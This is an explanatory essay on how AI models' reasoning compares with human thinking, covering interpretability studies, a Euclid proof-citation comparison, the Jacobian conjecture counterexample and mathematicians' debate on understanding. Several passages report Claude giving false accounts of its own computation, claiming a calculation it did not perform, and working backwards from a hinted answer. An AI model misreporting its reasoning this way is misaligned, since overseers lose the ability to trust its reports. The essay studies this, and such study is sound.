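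Language models learn some grammar in the same order as children. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues trained 48 small models and compared them with 54 children between 18 months and six years old. Both tended to master simple sentences before harder constructions such as relative clauses, but only some of the stages matched. Models and children can share this order and still differ greatly in their first words, because simple constructions are easier for almost any learner.

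Anthropic found several steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that resemble ordinary thinking. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. The model also activated features for "rabbit" before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

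Anthropic's researchers also gave the model a medical case, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and nausea. These details activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and for a rival explanation, bile duct disease. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm that diagnosis, such as disturbed vision. A doctor compares possible diagnoses in much the same way.

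Models also become more like one another as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared how language models group captions with how vision models group the matching pictures. The groupings match when, for example, a vision model places photographs of a harbour and a fishing boat close together and a language model does the same with their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these models are approaching the same description of the world. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar training data may explain part of the match, and may also explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes.

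People and models can get similar results by different methods. Holyoak (2025), in *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, reports that ChatGPT did about as well as college students on new analogy problems, and that the same problems were hard for both. He warns that ChatGPT may still use methods unavailable to people, because it does not share their limits on memory and attention. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* describes an experiment from the same period in which Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and early GPT models letter puzzles based on a rearranged alphabet. People still solved them well, but the models did worse than with the normal alphabet.

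### What people and models report about their methods

People also misreport how they reach decisions, so Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't necessarily set it apart from a student. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked.

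Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, because they cannot observe the real cause. Anthropic gave a very similar explanation for why Claude described carrying the one. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the quick, intuitive part of human thought. A model's false report of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence that it thinks unlike a human.

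The parallel is weaker for deliberate work. A student who adds two numbers by carrying goes through each step consciously and can usually report it. Teachers rely on this when they ask students to show their working. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer sometimes matches its internal computation, but not always. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found that it carried out internally the steps it had written down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer, as students do when the answer is in the back of the book.

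Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### How much interpretability can establish

A linear probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. AlphaZero's network might contain a value for king safety that has little influence on its moves. Changing something inside the model is a stronger test, so switching off arithmetic neurons or replacing Texas with California provides better evidence. Even these experiments show only that one path matters, and other paths may contribute to the same answer.

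In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of its findings might be artifacts of its tools. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a model working on a research problem may write many thousands of words.

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to explain models completely. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned more towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey argued that researchers need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models, and that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch it. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*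 (2025). Both teams still study models' internals. One newer tool, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It can reveal concepts that the model has not written down, without explaining every step that led to them.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a research essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are now understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) finds the work convincing in many respects but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to the leading companies' unpublished designs. Understanding single neurons is also not enough to explain a model's answer. Nikankin and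 colleagues could identify the rule behind nine in ten of the neurons that matter for subtraction, but to explain why the model got a particular problem wrong, they still had to add up the effects of all of them.

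## How AI proofs differ from human ones, and whether it matters

Researchers can compare models with mathematicians without looking inside the models, because a written proof shows which earlier results it relies on. In 2026 they made this comparison for theorems more than two thousand years old and for some of that year's new results.

### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Euclid's *Elements* (about 300 BC) starts from 132 definitions, five postulates (assumptions about geometry, such as that one can draw a line between any two points) and five common notions (general assumptions, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). It derives 465 propositions, and each proof may use only what came before. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had three models prove all 465 again. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three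 times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For every proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. It wrote its own proof and listed everything the proof used.

The researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

*J* = (items that both proofs cite) / (items that at least one of them cites)

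Suppose Heath cites propositions 4, 5 and 8, and a model cites propositions 5 and 8 and two definitions. The two lists share two of the five distinct items, so *J* is 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

Pairs of Opus proofs of the same proposition had an average similarity of about 0.68, while an Opus proof and Heath's averaged about 0.37. Around 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates or common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. When Opus cited earlier propositions, they tended to come from further back than Heath's. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up".

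In one case, Proposition 18 of Book V, the two proofs have no citations in common. In modern notation, the proposition states that if *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, then (*a* + *b*)/*b* = (*c* + *d*)/*d*. Euclid could not simply add 1 to both sides, because he did not treat ratios of lengths as numbers. By his definition, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d* if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is greater than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is greater than, equal to or less than *nd*, respectively. The proof in Heath's text assumes that the proposition is false and uses three earlier propositions to reach a contradiction. The model's proof shows directly that the ratios satisfy the definition.

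Such a check is short in modern notation. If *n* is greater than *m*, we can subtract *mb* from both sides of the comparison between *m*(*a* + *b*) and *nb*, which leaves *ma* and (*n* − *m*)*b*. By assumption, *mc* compares with (*n* − *m*)*d* in the same way, and adding *md* to both sides gives the comparison of *m*(*c* + *d*) with *nd*. If *n* is not greater than *m*, then *m*(*a* + *b*) is always larger than *nb*, and *m*(*c* + *d*) is larger than *nd*. Some mathematicians would prefer this proof. Later editors of the *Elements* objected that the traditional proof assumes that, for any three magnitudes, a fourth exists to complete the proportion. The direct check does not need this assumption.

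Li and colleagues also had an AI judge sort the proofs by how much they differed from Heath's. The table gives the number of propositions in each group after Opus corrected its errors.

| Model | Same citations | Same route in more or less detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 18 to 24 | 303 to 325 | 119 to 138 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 403 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 295 | 161 |

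Fable 5.1 took a different route for 34 propositions and GPT-6 Astra for 161, which makes it hard to speak of a single AI style. These counts are rough. Two of the researchers reviewed 18 of the Opus proofs judged to take a different route and agreed with the judge on all of them, though they found four borderline. Nobody reviewed the judge's verdicts on Fable or Astra.

### Problems with the comparison

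The contrast between 0.68 and 0.37 is less striking than it looks, because the 0.68 comes from comparing three runs of one model and mainly shows that Opus is consistent. Li and colleagues report that different models also resembled one another more than they resembled Heath overall, but the 0.68 does not measure this.

The lower figure depends heavily on the length of the citation lists. The researchers told the models to record everything they used, while a human author leaves out what readers will take for granted. Heath's text has 1,889 citations, or about 4.1 per proposition, while Opus averaged about 3,575, or 7.7 per proposition. Even if Opus had cited everything Heath does and then added more, the similarity would have been only about 4.1/7.7, or 0.53. Judging from the averages, a typical Opus proof shares about three of Heath's four citations and adds four or five more.

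These totals also suggest that Opus does not avoid established results. It cited earlier propositions about 2,145 times, compared with 1,640 times in Heath. The increase was larger for definitions and assumptions, which people usually leave unstated. Opus cited those about 1,430 times, compared with about 250 times in Heath.

A better test would have several mathematicians prove the same propositions and list everything they used. If two mathematicians' lists had a similarity of only 0.4, the model's 0.37 would be unremarkable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one human text cannot show how much human proofs vary.

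Some of the difference seems to be real. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations hardly changed. Longer citation lists also don't fully explain the different routes, which were more common for harder propositions. For Opus, the share of propositions proved by a different route rose from 10% among those with the shortest human proofs to 69% among those with the longest. Anyone writing a long proof has more choices, so proofs of research results probably diverge more than proofs of Euclid's propositions.

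### How people and companies write up results

Mathematicians usually learn about a new result from a written account, and some accounts are much more useful than others. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares AI and human accounts for 11 problems on which AI had made progress, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Ding matched AI texts with human papers of similar length on the same problem, giving 31 comparisons drawn from 58 human papers.

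Ding trained a statistical program for each of six qualities, using texts already known to have more or less of that quality. The program for attention to methods, for example, learned which words distinguish methods papers from announcements of results. The table gives the average difference between the AI and human texts in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the AI texts had more of the quality. The last column repeats the measurement on the complete AI texts for the five problems where this was possible.

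| Quality | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Complete texts, five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 | +0.05 |
| Linking different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 | +0.58 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 | −0.90 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 | −0.11 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 | −0.53 |

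In the main comparison, the AI texts emphasized settling the problem and linking fields more than the human texts did, while the human texts emphasized methods, limits and questions for future research more. But Ding based these scores on structured summaries of the AI texts. With the complete texts and somewhat different scoring programs, all six differences kept their direction, but five shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The difference in questions for future research almost disappeared.

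The human papers are also an uneven sample. Two problems about the equations of fluid flow account for 35 of the 58, and five problems have only one human paper each. Most of the problems were presumably still open when people wrote about them, and people with a partial result naturally have more to say about its limits and what to try next.

Ding cautions that the comparison shows how people and AI systems present research, not how they think. It is only indirect evidence even of how models write, because people helped prepare some of the AI manuscripts, including those for OpenAI's first ten results. A company that has just solved a famous problem also has its own reasons to emphasise the solution.

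### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture shows more directly what a correct result can lack. It dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map is invertible if the original list can be recovered from the new one. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally invertible, so no two lists close to that point produce the same result. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is invertible.

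In July 2026 Levent Alpöge disproved the conjecture using Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a very casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. If we write *u* for 1 + *xy*, the counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the list of these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

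Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check this on paper. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) points out that the map also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since one can leave the extra coordinates unchanged.

The formula doesn't show why it works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that it looks at first like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and here all of them are zero. Three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that anyone could find the map by brute force.

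Other people worked out a geometric explanation afterwards, and Tao rewrote it in simpler terms. It starts from the fact that a linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). We cannot tell from the cubic alone which of its three factors was the linear one, so there are three ways to undo the multiplication. But suppose we know that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1. If the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots become 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, the linear factor must be the one with the root 1.01. Multiplication is therefore locally invertible, as long as we fix the scale of the two polynomials and they never share a root. The three lists that go to (−1/4, 0, 0) correspond to the three ways of choosing the linear factor.

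This is not yet a counterexample because the pairs of polynomials form a space with too many dimensions. Tao cuts the space down to three dimensions and shows by calculation that, with the right cut, the result is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why that cut works. He also says he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm some calculations, so a model contributed to the explanation as well as the discovery.

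The formula was enough to disprove the conjecture. With the explanation, a mathematician can also ask whether multiplying other polynomials gives more counterexamples, or what prevents the same construction from working in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. A person who found the map would probably have had an idea like this first and published it with the formula. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether Fable 5 had such an idea.

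### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It describes problem solving as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which the signatories consider the main goal of mathematics. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight, and that mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. They fear that companies solving problems faster and faster, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, could damage the field that produces new ideas.

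The argument resembles the one about examinations. A solved problem was a good sign of insight because people needed new ideas to solve it and had to explain them before colleagues would accept the proof. With a model to find the proof and a proof checker to verify it, a problem can be solved and checked without anyone understanding the solution.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes: 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He never found a proof this way, but it helped him understand such sequences much better when he later learned about them at school.

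Gowers objects to ranking understanding and problem-solving as aims of mathematics. Some mathematicians want understanding because it helps them solve problems, others solve problems to gain understanding, and he does not think either group has the wrong attitude. He has a particular reason to care how proofs are found, because his research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models then succeeded without using any of the group's insights. He still thinks it is worthwhile to study how people prove theorems, though one of the main reasons for doing so has gone.

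Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) is more critical. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than the number of results, but notes that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for doing this efficiently.

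Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compares language models' proofs with the earlier computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map. That proof has too many steps for a person to check by hand, but people wrote the program and know what each step does. They cannot see why a language model chose a particular line of argument. Moradifam expects mathematicians to build proofs less and interpret them more, which may produce a different kind of understanding.

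Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury in some sense, but Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason to doubt this. People who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they may ask for the wrong theorem. Even a machine that answered every question correctly would not help them choose what to ask. People still chose the questions in the year's successes.

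### Lookup tables and aeroplanes

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass Turing's test of written conversation with no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and types the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both the answers a system gives and how it produces them.

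Nobody could build this machine. If a judge makes 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities, the machine would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block was making a point about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

The mathematical equivalent of Block's machine would be a program that writes out every string of symbols in order of length and runs a proof checker on each. It would eventually prove every provable statement, without any insight. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so a model that finds a long proof within hours must have some way of narrowing the search enormously. A lookup table also cannot contain a proof that nobody has written yet. Block's argument therefore gives little reason to think that models which settle open problems work like his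 machine. It is a better warning about exams, since a model's training data may well contain the answers.

People who think it doesn't matter how a proof is produced often compare AI with flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig argue in their standard AI textbook that people learned to fly once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Nobody thinks an aeroplane's flight is less real because it doesn't flap its wings. But aeroplanes and gliding birds both stay up by pushing air downwards, and physics explains why this works. No comparable theory of research explains which differences between a mathematician and a model are unimportant, like not flapping, and which matter, like having no wings.

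In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argued against judging models by whether they work the way humans do. People may take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when something incidental, such as the form of the question, caused the failure. They may also dismiss a successful strategy merely because people don't use it, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. Someone who makes this second mistake would deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, because it does not carry the 1. A better test is whether its method also works for other sums, which a model or a student that had only memorized answers would fail.

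This seems right as an account of ability, but a model's resemblance to people can still be useful evidence. Centuries of experience show that the methods people use to solve hard problems can also sustain years of open-ended research. We could draw on that experience to judge a model that used the same methods. Different methods may be just as good or better, but researchers have to find that out separately.

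### When the means matter

How a result was found makes no difference to whether it is true. Lean applies the same rules to every line of a proof regardless of who wrote it, and the Jacobian counterexample works however Fable 5 found it. The method matters a little more when there is no formal proof, because referees look hardest at the places where human authors tend to go wrong, and an AI's errors may be elsewhere.

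How well people can understand a result depends more on the written proof than on how it was found. An unfamiliar argument need not be long. GPT-6 Astra took more unusual routes through Euclid than Fable 5.1 did, but its proofs averaged 375 words, close to Heath's 314, while Fable's averaged 702. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent references to distant definitions make proofs harder to read, but they did not test this on readers. Developers could train models to write in a more familiar way without changing how they search for proofs.

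How a model succeeds matters a great deal for predicting whether its success will extend to new work. The orbit model's excellent predictions, for example, did not reveal that it lacked a law of force it could use elsewhere. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) considers models' absorption of the entire past literature a key ingredient of their success in mathematics. This helps when a solution combines published ideas, but it is less clear how much it helps when one requires a new concept.

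In the summer of 2026, before the autumn's results, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* observed that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains such a framework, because there is no readable version of the proof.

Inferring a lasting limit from what models have not done so far is also risky. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that if models were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, they would already have produced many more results, because they work so fast. He expected the situation to change quickly, and two months later OpenAI published manuscripts on 372 open problems.

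An AI's resemblance to people matters most for predicting its failures. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight because repeated pressure changes had cracked the metal of their cabins. Knowledge of birds was no help in predicting this. Similarly, teachers and supervisors have long experience of how students go wrong, but it helps them predict a model's mistakes only to the extent that the model goes wrong in similar ways.

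In the Euclid experiment, Opus made 26 errors in 1,395 proofs. Heath's proofs of the propositions it got wrong averaged 755 words, more than twice the usual length. Li and colleagues call the errors incidental because Opus never failed at the same proposition in all three runs. But it failed at four propositions in two of them. If errors were equally likely everywhere, the expected number of such propositions would be only about 0.5, so some propositions were clearly harder for Opus than others, and a teacher could have guessed roughly which.

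The same teacher would probably not have foreseen the gap between GPT-5's ability to plan chemical syntheses and its ability to read spectra. To find such gaps, people have to test a model on the work they want it to do. Investigators of the Comet crashes similarly put a whole cabin in a tank of water and varied the pressure until the metal failed.
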